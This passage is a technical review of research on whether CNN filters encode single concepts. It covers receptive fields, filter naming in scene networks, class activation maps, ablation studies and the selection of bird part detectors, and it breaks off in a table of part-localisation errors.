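# Selecting CNN units that describe scenes and object parts, and whether each filter encodes one concept

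## Filters, feature maps and the single-concept assumption

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image-processing program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. During training, the network receives photographs with one label each, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. Although nobody marks which part of a photograph justifies its label, researchers have found components in trained networks that respond to wheels, lamps, beds or the faces of dogs.

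If a network trained only to tell bedrooms from kitchens already contains a component that responds to beds, that component could be used to find beds without paying anyone to draw boxes around them. From 2014 on, several research groups did this, and much of their work assumed that each component represents one concept. Other researchers disputed that assumption from the start. One difficulty is that it combines several claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

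### How a convolutional layer produces feature maps

Many of the founding experiments used AlexNet, the network that made CNNs the standard tool for classifying images in 2012, or a close copy of it. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. The last layer gives one score for each of 1,000 categories.

A filter in conv1 is a block of 11×11×3 weights, one for every pixel of a small square window in each of the three colour channels. The layer places the window in a corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large when the pixels in the window resemble the pattern in the weights. If the sum is negative, the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function replaces it with zero. The window then moves four pixels and the layer repeats the calculation. On an image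 227 pixels wide, this gives (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction, so the filter produces a 55×55 grid of numbers called its feature map. Conv1 has 96 filters with different weights, so it produces 96 maps, and each map is one channel of the layer's output.

A filter uses the same weights at every position, so it responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs. Cao, Liu and colleagues (*Where to Focus*, 2016) therefore treat a feature map as a table of detection scores, with the filter as the detector. In the maps they inspected, early layers picked out edges and dots, while late layers responded in only a few places, often to a shape or an object part such as a wheel.

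Deeper layers apply the same operation to maps instead of pixels. A conv5 filter covers a 3×3 window in each of 192 conv4 maps, so it has 1,728 weights. Conv4 has 384 maps, but the original AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, and each conv5 filter had access only to the half on its own card. Between some of the layers, a simpler step called max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a map. Dive into Deep Learning's textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* gives the window as 3×3 and the step as two positions, after the first, second and fifth convolutions. Pooling therefore turns the 256 conv5 maps of 13×13 into 256 maps of 6×6, the layer called pool5, and loses some of the information about where each response occurred.

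With depth, each number in a map comes to depend on more of the image. Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, define the receptive field as all the input pixels from which some path through the network leads to that number. A conv1 entry depends on 11 pixels in each direction. An entry of pool1 combines three neighbouring conv1 entries in each direction, spaced four pixels apart, and so depends on 11 + 2·4 = 19 pixels. In general, a window of *k* positions adds (*k* − 1) times the spacing, measured in pixels, of the entries below it. Combined with the map sizes that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, list for the same architecture, the figures are these:

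| Layer | Maps | Size of each map | Receptive field (pixels per side) | Spacing of entries (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55×55 | 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 96 | 27×27 | 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27×27 | 51 | 8 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13×13 | 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13×13 | 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13×13 | 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13×13 | 163 | 16 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6×6 | 195 | 32 |

The theoretical receptive field of a conv5 unit covers about half the area of the image, so it can contain both the head and the neck of a horse, or a bed and the lamp beside it. Zhou and colleagues found that the region that measurably affects a unit's response is much smaller.

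Even with fields this large, the position of a response in a late map is informative about the position of an object part, which is necessary for locating parts with these maps. Long and colleagues tested this with keypoints, such as the left eye of a cat, which annotators had marked in photographs of twenty object categories. They used a linear classifier to identify each keypoint from the responses at the nearest grid position. It was right in 56% of cases on average with conv4 and 54% with conv5, compared with 51% for the best setting of SIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor widely used at the time. However, the conv5 classifier used all 256 maps at that position, so its success does not show that a single map would have been enough.

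### Two meanings of "unit"

Papers in this field use the word "unit" in two ways, and readers need to know which one a paper uses to interpret its unit counts. Zhou and colleagues count each filter as one unit, whatever the size of its map, and list 256 units in conv5 and 256 in pool5. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, count each position in each channel as a unit, which gives 13×13×256 = 43,264 units in conv5 and 9,216 in pool5.

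From here on, "filter" means the detector together with its whole map, and "unit" means a single entry of that map. This report says "filter" even where Zhou and colleagues write "unit". Naming a filter "head" gives the same meaning to all 169 positions of its conv5 map, while selecting units makes it possible to name one peak of the map "head" and another "neck".

### Pattern retrieval

Researchers first tried to understand what filters respond to by finding or generating the images that activate a filter most and looking at them. *Net2Vec* and other papers later debated what such visualizations prove.

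*Net2Vec* (2018), a study of how networks spread concepts over filters, points out that such pictures are often used to argue that single filters encode a concept. But when earlier researchers replaced a layer's filters with random mixtures of them, the image patches that most activated each mixture also looked coherent, which weakens the argument.

Other early work examined a network's responses without visualizing single filters. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) masked the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five frontal photographs of dogs and compared how the network's responses changed. In layer 5, the changes were more consistent across photographs for these parts than for random regions. This experiment helps explain the network but doesn't extract anything from it for use elsewhere.

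Zhang and colleagues use "pattern retrieval" for studies that go beyond "passive visualization" and actively retrieve units from a CNN for some application. They liken it to the extraction of mid-level features, an older line of work in computer vision that looked for image patches more informative than edges and smaller than whole scenes. Their examples are Zhou and colleagues, who selected filters to describe scenes, and Marcel Simon and colleagues, who discovered objects in unlabelled images and, with the help of annotations, selected a filter for each object part. A longer version of the paper, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), defines pattern retrieval slightly differently, as retrieving "units with specific meanings", a definition that already assumes units have such meanings.

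Both versions object that in this literature "most methods simply assumed that each filter mainly encoded a single visual concept". Zhang and colleagues argue that a filter in a high convolutional layer encodes a mixture of patterns, and they give the example of a filter whose feature map responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. The survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) also describes a filter in a high layer as usually a mixture, but this adds little independent support because the survey is summarising the explanatory graph, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose for separating such mixtures.

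The charge that earlier work assumes one concept per filter takes up one sentence in a review of related work, and it fits some of that work poorly. Zhou and colleagues hardly made that assumption about every filter. They had people judge the 60 images that activated each filter most, and set aside filters for which 75% or fewer of the images fitted a common label. They also reported that 115 of the 256 pool5 filters in their scene network did not detect objects. However, they looked only at the strongest responses, and Zhang and colleagues are also interested in the weaker ones.

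### Three claims in one assumption

Much of this disagreement goes away once one splits the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state as a single proposition, into three claims about a filter:

1. The peak claim: its strongest responses, over a large set of images, share one concept.
2. The full-range claim: all its responses above noise share that concept.
3. The sole-carrier claim: the network carries the concept in this filter alone.

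The full-range claim includes the peak claim. The sole-carrier claim is separate, because a filter that is the only one in its layer to respond to lamps could also respond to dogs.

If the horse filter always produced higher peaks on heads than on necks, its 60 strongest responses would all show heads. The peak claim would then hold, but the lower peaks on necks would contradict the full-range claim. These peak heights are hypothetical, but measurements on real filters point the same way. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded AlexNet's responses to 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly, covering 233 of the 256 conv5 filters. They concluded that the share of a single class among a filter's 60 strongest images gives a misleadingly high estimate of its selectivity. Over the full set of photographs, even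 the most selective components missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or did both.

Only a filter's responses to other classes count against the full-range claim. A filter that detects one kind of lamp can respond only to lamps and still miss most of them. The measure is also a problem, because Gale and colleagues scored AlexNet's filters against ImageNet's categories. A perfect wheel detector would score badly, since wheels occur on cars, buses and bicycles.

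The lamp filters in Zhou and colleagues' scene network illustrate how the full-range claim can hold while the sole-carrier claim fails. Six of the network's pool5 filters detect lamps, 15 detect buildings and nine detect people. If each of the six lamp filters responds only to lamps, all six satisfy the full-range claim, but none is the sole carrier of "lamp". This assumption is generous, because for one of the filters, 84% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly fitted the label. Zhou and colleagues observe that each filter is tuned to a particular type of lamp, but three of the filters they illustrate have the same label, "ceiling lamp". Someone who defended the sole-carrier claim by treating each type of lamp as a separate concept would therefore have to divide "ceiling lamp" again.

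It is unclear how narrowly or broadly a concept may be defined, which is a problem for all three claims. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (2021) tags each filter with the names of the image classes that activate it. One filter received the tags table lamp, yurt and lampshade. It fails as a lamp detector, because a yurt is a tent, but it may be faultless as a trapezoid detector. Another filter was tagged goldfinch, toucan and European fire salamander, which share a black and yellow pattern. An observer who may choose the description after seeing the images will usually find one that fits, which makes the peak claim hard to refute. Researchers still give each filter a name, and *LLEXICORP* (2025) automates this by prompting a language model to name the visual pattern common to a filter's images. Its rules for matching the name to a new image are loose. One sample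 output accepts a region showing fries because their elongated shape and parallel arrangement resemble the concept described.

A retrieval method may need only one of the three claims. Marking a lamp wherever a filter's response exceeds a high threshold requires the peak claim to hold down to that threshold. Taking the highest peak of a map as the position of the head in every photograph, as Zhang and colleagues did in a baseline for comparison, requires the full-range claim, because the highest remaining peak may be on the neck when the head is hidden. The sole-carrier claim is necessary when one concludes that a photograph contains no lamp because the filter doesn't respond, or deletes the filter to try to stop the network from recognising lamps.

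Cao and colleagues assume even less about what each filter encodes. To find photographs of the same object as in a query image, they treat the area where a feature map is above zero as a candidate region and add up the responses of all the filters within it. The regions don't need names, and one that covers both head and neck works well. Many of the regions in a photograph overlap, so they group similar ones, which reduces 512 regions to about 30.

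## Finding filters that describe scenes

Zhou and colleagues looked for object detectors in a scene classifier because the parts of a scene are easier to name than the parts of an object. A bedroom contains a bed, a side table, a lamp, walls and a floor, and if a scene network contains bed detectors, an observer should recognise them easily. People divide a face into eyes, a nose and a mouth because these parts have functions and names, but a network might recognise faces by other pieces that have neither.

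"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" compares two networks with AlexNet's architecture. Places-CNN learned 205 scene categories from 2.4 million photographs and classifies 50.0% of new photographs correctly. ImageNet-CNN learned 1,000 object categories from 1.3 million photographs and classifies 57.4% correctly. Places-CNN was trained with scene labels such as bedroom and art gallery, which don't identify individual objects.

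### Simplified images

Before examining any filter, Zhou and colleagues tested whether Places-CNN relies on objects. They divided a correctly classified photograph into segments and removed them one at a time, each time choosing the segment whose removal lowered the correct category's score least. They stopped when the network misclassified the image. The result, a "minimal image representation", contains roughly the least information the network needs to recognise the scene.

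In a second version of the experiment, they removed whole objects instead of automatically computed segments. They used the SUN database, which has 8,220 photographs with outlines of the objects in them. The bed remained in 87% of the minimal bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the minimal bookstore images, paintings in 81% of the art gallery images and carousels in 75% of the amusement park images.

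These percentages describe the network as a whole. The bed could remain because one filter detects beds, or because a hundred filters each respond weakly to some aspect of a bed. The procedure removes objects one at a time and never restores them, so a different set of objects might have been enough for some photographs. The experiment makes it plausible that the network contains object detectors, but finding them requires looking at individual filters.

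### Measuring where a filter looks

If a pool5 unit used its whole theoretical receptive field, it would be hard to tell which object the unit was responding to, so Zhou and colleagues measured the region that affects its response in practice.

They ran about 200,000 images through the network, roughly half of them scenes and half single objects, and picked the images that produced the highest responses in the filter under study. In each of these, they covered an 11×11-pixel square with a random patch and recorded how much the response changed, then repeated the measurement, moving the patch three pixels at a time. On an image 227 pixels wide, the patch has (227 − 11)/3 + 1 = 73 positions in each direction, or 5,329 in total, which fits the "about 5000" altered copies per image that they report.

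The changes form a discrepancy map, with large values where the patch disturbed the response most. A bed may be on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, so averaging the maps directly would blur them. Zhou and colleagues therefore centred each map on the position of the strongest response before averaging. The region that stands out in the average is the filter's empirical receptive field. The table gives its mean size in each layer, with the spread across filters.

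| Layer | Theoretical size (pixels per side) | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In pool5, the empirical receptive field covers about a seventh of the area of the theoretical one. It is roughly a third as wide as the image, a plausible size for an object in a room. Its size is nearly the same in both networks, although they learned different tasks.

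The method may underestimate some fields. An 11-pixel patch hides only a small piece of a bed, and if the rest of the bed keeps the response high, the map shows no change there. The method also measures the field only on the images that excite the filter most. A filter that responds strongly to beds and weakly to something larger would get a field that fits the beds.

A small receptive field limits how much image content a unit can mix at one position. But the filter uses the same weights everywhere, so it can still respond to a bed at one position and a sofa at another.

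### Naming the filters

Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields to cut out the region of each image that a filter responded to. They showed the 60 strongest cut-outs for each filter to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, and a worker could submit the task only after marking these as misfits.

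A filter's precision is the share of images that fit its name. One pool5 filter was named "legs" with a precision of 96%, and another "ocean" with 93%. A filter named "pool table" reached 70%, and one named "shrubs" 54%. The 75% threshold allows up to 14 of 60 images not to fit the name, and about 60% of the filters in each layer passed it.

The share of filters that passed is about the same in every layer. In pool1 and pool2, many of these filters respond to simple elements and colours, while conv4 and pool5 have more filters for objects and scenes. A filter for the colour blue can therefore pass as easily as a filter for beds. High precision means that a filter's strongest responses have something nameable in common, and the filter counts as an object detector only if the worker chose the object level for it.

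For about 40% of the filters, a worker who could choose any name found none that covered more than three quarters of the 60 images. Even by this lenient standard, the peak claim (that a filter's strongest responses share one concept) is false for those filters.

### Which objects have filters

To count the objects, Zhou and colleagues matched the workers' names for pool5 filters to the object categories of the SUN database. The largest group in Places-CNN is the 15 filters for buildings. ImageNet-CNN has 15 filters for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. A network's training categories clearly influence which detectors it develops, but Places-CNN develops detectors for more kinds of object than ImageNet-CNN even though it was trained without object labels.

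The paper reports that 115 pool5 filters in Places-CNN don't detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. Zhou's slides for a talk, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give 151 object detectors for the same layer, and 59 for ImageNet-CNN. The two counts for Places-CNN cannot both be right. The published paper is the better source, and on either count the detectors make up more than half of the layer. However, the paper's broad list of objects includes grass, water and sky, which many people would call surfaces or regions.

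Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations for why some objects have many filters and others have none. A network might develop filters for the objects it sees most often, or for the objects that best tell scenes apart. They measured frequency by counting how often each object occurs in SUN. They measured usefulness by using the annotations to calculate how well each object alone identifies a scene category, then counting the categories for which it was the most informative object. The number of filters for an object has a correlation of 0.54 with its frequency and 0.84 with its usefulness. For example, walls are the most common object in the database, but several less common objects have more filters.

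A correlation of 0.84 is good evidence that training favours useful objects. Zhou and colleagues point out that detectors emerge only for objects that are informative for the task, so a scene classifier is unlikely to contain a detector for something that occurs equally in every kind of room.

Once its filters have been named, Places-CNN can produce a short description of a photograph in a single run. The last layer gives the scene category. Wherever a named filter responds above a threshold, one can draw a box labeled with the filter's name and use the strength of the response as a measure of confidence.

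### How well the names hold beyond the top 60

Each name is based on only sixty images, which is 0.03% of the total if Zhou and colleagues drew them from the 200,000 images they used for the receptive fields. A box in a new photograph will usually come from a weaker response than any the workers saw.

In a further test, Zhou and colleagues compared the regions where a filter responds in SUN photographs with the outlines of the object it is named after. They report intersection over union (IoU) and average precision. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Average precision measures how well the filter's responses rank the object above everything else, so a bed filter scores high if most beds produce stronger responses than anything that isn't a bed. The paper illustrates the test with eight objects.

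| Object | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 24.6% | 81.1% |
| Building | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Mountain | 11.3% | 47.6% |
| Sofa | 10.8% | 36.2% |
| Fireplace | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Wardrobe | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Billiard table | 3.2% | 42.6% |
| Washing machine | 3.2% | 34.4% |

The bed filter is a good detector for a network trained without bed labels. Its IoU of 24.6% isn't directly comparable to an average precision of 81.1% because the two measure different things. A region that covered exactly a quarter of the bed and nothing else would have an IoU of 25%, but would still correctly indicate that there is a bed and roughly where it is.

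The other seven are much weaker. Zhou and colleagues call the performance of many filters "very high", but among their examples only the bed exceeds 50% average precision. The low values are a reason to doubt the full-range claim that all responses of these filters fit their names. They don't settle the matter, because missed objects also lower average precision and wouldn't contradict the claim as false alarms would.

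Cost is one reason for looking only at the strongest responses. People have to judge every image for every filter, and most images produce no response worth judging. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the labelling cost by a factor of about 30 with importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often and corrects the statistics for the uneven sampling. Together with the study's other methods, this lowered the estimated price of a large evaluation from $108,000 to $720. Zhou and colleagues had no such method in 2014, but anyone who labels filters today can afford to check the weaker responses too.

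### Class activation mapping

A list of named filters does not show how much each one contributes to classifying a scene as a bedroom. In AlexNet, two fully connected layers with 4,096 entries each lie between pool5 and the class scores, so every filter affects every class through many paths. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed these layers to connect the filters directly to the class scores.

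Their modified network reduces each map of the last convolutional layer to a single number, its average over all positions. A final layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up, with one set of weights for each class. Take one class, and let fₖ(x, y) be the response of filter k at position (x, y), Fₖ the sum of these responses over all positions, and wₖ the weight of filter k for the class. (An average differs from a sum only by a constant factor, which the weights can absorb.) The score of the class is

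S = Σₖ wₖ · Fₖ

Since the order of addition makes no difference, one can add up the filters at each position first:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(x, y)

The grid of values M(x, y) is the class activation map. Its values add up to S, so each value is its position's contribution to the score. Suppose a network has only three filters, for beds, lamps and sinks, and their weights for "bedroom" are 2, 1 and −1. Where their responses are 3, 0 and 1, the map's value is 2·3 + 1·0 − 1·1 = 5. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph shows which regions raise the class's score.

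Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects. They kept the region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The test counts a photograph as correct if one of five guesses has both the right category and an accurate box. Their best network, which was trained without boxes, failed on 43.0% of ImageNet's validation photographs. With a more elaborate choice of boxes, it failed on 37.1% of the test photographs. Of two networks trained with annotated boxes, an AlexNet failed on 34.2% and a GoogLeNet, a later and deeper network, failed on 26.7%.

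Removing AlexNet's fully connected layers raised its classification error from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers then lowered it to 44.9%.

The weights can also be used to select filters for a scene. Sorting the filters by wₖ for a class ranks them, and the images that most excite the top filters show what they detect. In a network trained on scenes, the top filters for "living room" detect sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" detect blackboards, chairs and tables. Zhou and colleagues infer that the network learns a "bag of words", in which each word is a filter that helps to identify the class.

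The map doesn't depend on the single-concept assumption. If the sofa filter also responds to dogs, the map for "living room" will correctly highlight a dog, because the dog raised the score. The ranking does depend on the assumption, because it describes living rooms only after someone names the filters. Zhou and colleagues again named them by their strongest responses, but the weight wₖ multiplies every response of the filter, including the weak ones that nobody has looked at.

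The ranking can also overrate a filter that has a large weight but usually small responses, because a filter's contribution to the score is wₖ · Fₖ. To learn how much the network depends on a filter, one has to remove it and measure how much performance drops.

### Removing filters

This kind of experiment is called ablation. It usually involves setting a filter's whole map to zero for every image and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the network uses the named filters to recognise scenes, removing them should make it recognise scenes less accurately.

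Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that removing the most selective filters did no more damage than removing others. They defined a filter's selectivity as (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is its mean response to the class it responds to most and μ₂ is its mean response to all other classes. Selectivity is 0 for a filter that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a filter that responds to only one. The finding held in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, selectivity and damage had a correlation of −0.43. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers the two were unrelated.

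Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective filters "may be misleading". If so, a catalogue of named filters could list components that the network can do without. But they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as objects or parts, and they say it is unclear whether the result applies to those features. The difference matters for scenes because beds occur in several classes, so a flawless bed detector, like the perfect wheel detector, would score badly on class selectivity.

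Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the problem was that Morcos and colleagues had measured damage over all classes together. If a network with 365 scene classes loses 15 percentage points of accuracy on one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 15/365, or 0.04 points. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed a bed filter from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on these classes, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 filters, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

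Picking the largest of 365 class accuracy losses exaggerates a filter's effect, since some class will do badly by chance whichever filter is removed. The researchers therefore used two baselines. Removing the five filters that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen filters made almost no difference. When the researchers removed random mixtures of filters instead of single filters, the largest loss on any class was smaller, which suggests that information about a class is concentrated in individual filters to some degree.

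A filter's agreement with labelled visual concepts is only a moderately good predictor of which class its removal will harm most. Using that agreement, a simple statistical model picked the right class out of 365 in 38.7% of cases, more than a hundred times the rate expected from guessing.

The training method also affects how concentrated the information is. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen filters during training, encourages a network to spread information over many filters. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to conv5, the largest losses became much smaller and fewer filters matched a nameable concept, while accuracy fell by 2%. Batch normalization, which rescales each filter's responses during training, had a similar but weaker effect on the losses. Morcos and colleagues also found lower class selectivity in networks trained with batch normalization. So even if a catalogue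 of filters is useful for one network, a catalogue made for another network with the same architecture may not be.

### Twenty filters for a ski resort

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed ablation study of scene classes. They used VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, trained on 365 scene classes. Its last convolutional layer has 512 filters. They labelled each filter using Network Dissection, an automatic method that compares the regions where the filter responds strongly with the output of an image segmentation program. They then removed filters to see which classes the network recognized less accurately.

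Single-class accuracy is how often the network correctly tells photographs of one class from photographs of all others, where guessing gives 50%. For "ski resort", the intact network reached 81.4%. The four filters whose individual removal reduced this accuracy most detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered it to 64.0%, eliminating more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. Removing the 20 most important filters lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

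In the reverse experiment, Bau and colleagues kept the 20 filters and removed the other 492. The network could still recognise ski resorts with an accuracy of 77.7%, but its accuracy over all classes was only 2.1%. They ranked the filters on training photographs and measured accuracy on different ones, so the result isn't an artefact of choosing filters to fit the test. Other scenes showed a similar pattern. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important filters for a class left an accuracy of 53.0% on that class, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

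Bau and colleagues also found that filters important for many classes match nameable concepts better than filters important for one class or none. This helps explain the disagreement with Morcos and colleagues, whose measure underrates filters that are important for many classes.

In another experiment, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree filters responded less strongly, while the bed, head and sofa filters responded more strongly at places where there were no such objects. The named filters thus account for this mistake as well as for correct answers. The experiment also shows that a bed filter can respond strongly to an image without a bed, although only after the image was deliberately manipulated.

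Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation can't show whether selective filters are necessary, because it damages a network that has already learned to rely on them. Ablation can also miss important information that several filters duplicate. They instead added a term to the training objective that penalises class selectivity. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the penalty improved accuracy by more than 2%. In one trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced mean selectivity by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, and lost only about 2% accuracy. They found that the selectivity had mostly disappeared, rather than moved from single filters into combinations of filters.

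A network can therefore classify well without class-selective filters. This doesn't contradict the ski resort result, which concerns a network trained without such a penalty. If ordinary training produces a snow filter that the network uses, one can retrieve it and describe scenes with it, even if another network could do without one. The penalty, like the earlier study by Morcos and colleagues, concerned selectivity for classes, so filters for snow or beds might have survived it.

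### Which claim the ablations support

The ablation results don't support the claim that the network carries a concept in only one filter. In Bau and colleagues' network, several filters match "airplane" and several match "head", just as six filters match lamps in Places-CNN. Removing the bed filter lowered bedroom accuracy by 15 points, but not to zero. The network may have had other bed filters, or it may have recognised the rooms by their lamps and wardrobes. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures scene classification.

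The ablations show that the named filters matter for classifying scenes, but they don't support the full-range claim, because setting a map to zero removes its weak responses together with its strong ones. If the snow filter also responded moderately to white tablecloths, removing it would reduce accuracy on "ski resort" just as much, and no one would notice the response to tablecloths unless they also checked whether accuracy fell on restaurants.

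*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tests which responses a network uses by masking only those within a given range in the last layer before the classifier. It concludes that networks use responses of every size, since masking the weaker ones would hardly change the predictions if only the strongest were used. It also finds that the weakest responses are mostly unspecialised, because the labels that fit them also fit the responses of networks with random weights. A filter's label is least certain for the responses in between, which affect the predictions but which the usual labelling procedure ignores. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) similarly finds that examples with mid-range network outputs reveal misleading associations that are harder to see in examples with the highest outputs.

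The scene studies support the peak claim for filters that pass a test of precision. Bau and colleagues' airplane filter shows how much less precise a filter can be below its peak. They used Network Dissection to find the filter in a scene classifier, then tested it on ImageNet, where two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. When they counted every photograph with a peak response above 23.4 as an airplane, the balanced accuracy was 85.6%. This is the average of the share of airplanes accepted and the share of other photographs rejected. The result is impressive for a filter that never received a label for airplanes. But if both shares are 85.6% and all classes are equally large, about 84 photographs of other things exceed the threshold for every airplane that does. A higher threshold would remove many of these false alarms but miss more airplanes. Gale and colleagues found the same trade-off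 in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet filters that earlier work had described as object detectors, with low hit rates and many false alarms.

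## Finding filters that locate object parts

A filter that describes a scene only has to respond when its object is present. Locating a part is harder because the filter must also respond in the right place in every photograph. Researchers wanted part locations for fine-grained classification, which means telling apart categories that look alike, such as bird species. If two species differ mainly in throat colour, a close-up of the throat helps a classifier more than the whole photograph does.

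The usual test is CUB200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators drew a box around each bird and marked 15 body parts, from the beak to the tail. This work is expensive, so a group at the University of Jena tried to get part locations from the filters of a pretrained network.

### Part detector discovery

In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) used the 256 pool5 filters of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The entries of a pool5 map are 32 pixels apart, too coarse to separate an eye from a beak, so they used gradients instead. The gradient of a filter's response with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the response changes when the pixel changes slightly. Calculating it for every pixel gives a map at the photograph's full resolution, with large values where the image content affects the filter's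 response.

A pool5 map has 36 entries, and each has its own gradient map. Simon and colleagues sum the 36 gradient maps, which takes one backward pass through the network instead of 36. Positive and negative gradients can cancel in the sum. They consider this negligible because each entry depends on a separate area of the image, and they mention a small set of experiments that supports this view. Their reason is weak because the regions that measurably affect neighbouring pool5 entries are about 70 pixels wide and therefore overlap.

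The next step reduces the map to one point by fitting a Gaussian mixture to it. The mixture describes the map as two bell-shaped clusters of pixels, with each pixel weighted by the size of its gradient. The centre of the more prominent cluster is the filter's location in that photograph.

To choose a filter for a part, such as the head, they compare these locations with the annotations. Let μᵢₖ be the location of filter k in photograph i, and zᵢ the annotated position of the head. They assume that the true position scatters around the filter's location in a normal distribution with the same spread for every filter. The filter that makes the annotations most probable is then the one with the smallest sum of squared distances:

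k̂ = argminₖ Σᵢ ‖μᵢₖ − zᵢ‖²

In a new photograph, the method uses the chosen filter's location as the predicted position of the head. If the filter's gradient map is zero everywhere, the method marks the head as hidden.

Two variants need only the boxes around the birds. One counts how often a filter's location falls inside the box and selects the filters with the highest counts. The other penalizes a filter only for locations outside the box, by their distance from its border. Both select filters whose locations fall somewhere on the bird, but neither identifies which part.

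### Two filters and four photographs

An example shows how the formula treats a filter that responds to more than one part. Suppose four photographs show birds in the same pose, with the tail ten units from the head. Filter A's location is on the head in two photographs and on the tail in the other two. Filter B's location is on the neck in all four, three units from the head and seven from the tail.

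| Photograph | A's location | A: squared distance to head | B's location | B: squared distance to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | head | 0 | neck | 9 |
| 2 | head | 0 | neck | 9 |
| 3 | tail | 100 | neck | 9 |
| 4 | tail | 100 | neck | 9 |
| Sum | | 200 | | 36 |

The formula selects B as the head detector, although A locates the head exactly in half of the photographs and B never does. Because the distances are squared, a few large errors add more to the sum than many small ones, which penalizes filters that alternate between parts. For the tail, A's sum is again 200 and B's is 4 · 49 = 196, so B also becomes the tail detector. The formula selects the filter with the smallest sum for each part, however large that sum is. If every other filter were more than about 7.1 units from the head in each photograph, the formula would select A, which would place the head on the tail half of the time.

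The formula doesn't rule out a different kind of mixture. Suppose a filter responds to both the head and the tail in every photograph, but always slightly more strongly to the head. The two clusters of the Gaussian mixture then fit the two parts, and the method keeps the larger one. The filter's location is always on the head and its sum is zero, so it looks like a perfect head detector. But when a bird's head is hidden, the filter still responds to the tail, so its gradient map isn't zero and the method reports a head where the tail is.

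### Eight parts from one filter

Simon and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and annotated positions of each part as a fraction of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. The average error was 0.16. It rose to 0.17 when the method searched the whole photograph, and also when they used the pixel with the largest gradient instead of the cluster's centre.

For comparison they used part transfer, a method that Göring, Rodner and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Part Transfer for Fine-grained Recognition*, had developed. It copies the annotated part positions from training photographs in which the bird has a similar overall shape, and its average error was 0.18. The supplement to the Jena paper lists the chosen filter and the errors for each part:

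| Filter | Part | Error of the filter | Error of part transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 | Throat | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 208 | Left eye | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 208 | Right eye | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 208 | Breast | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 208 | Nape | 0.15 | 0.13 |
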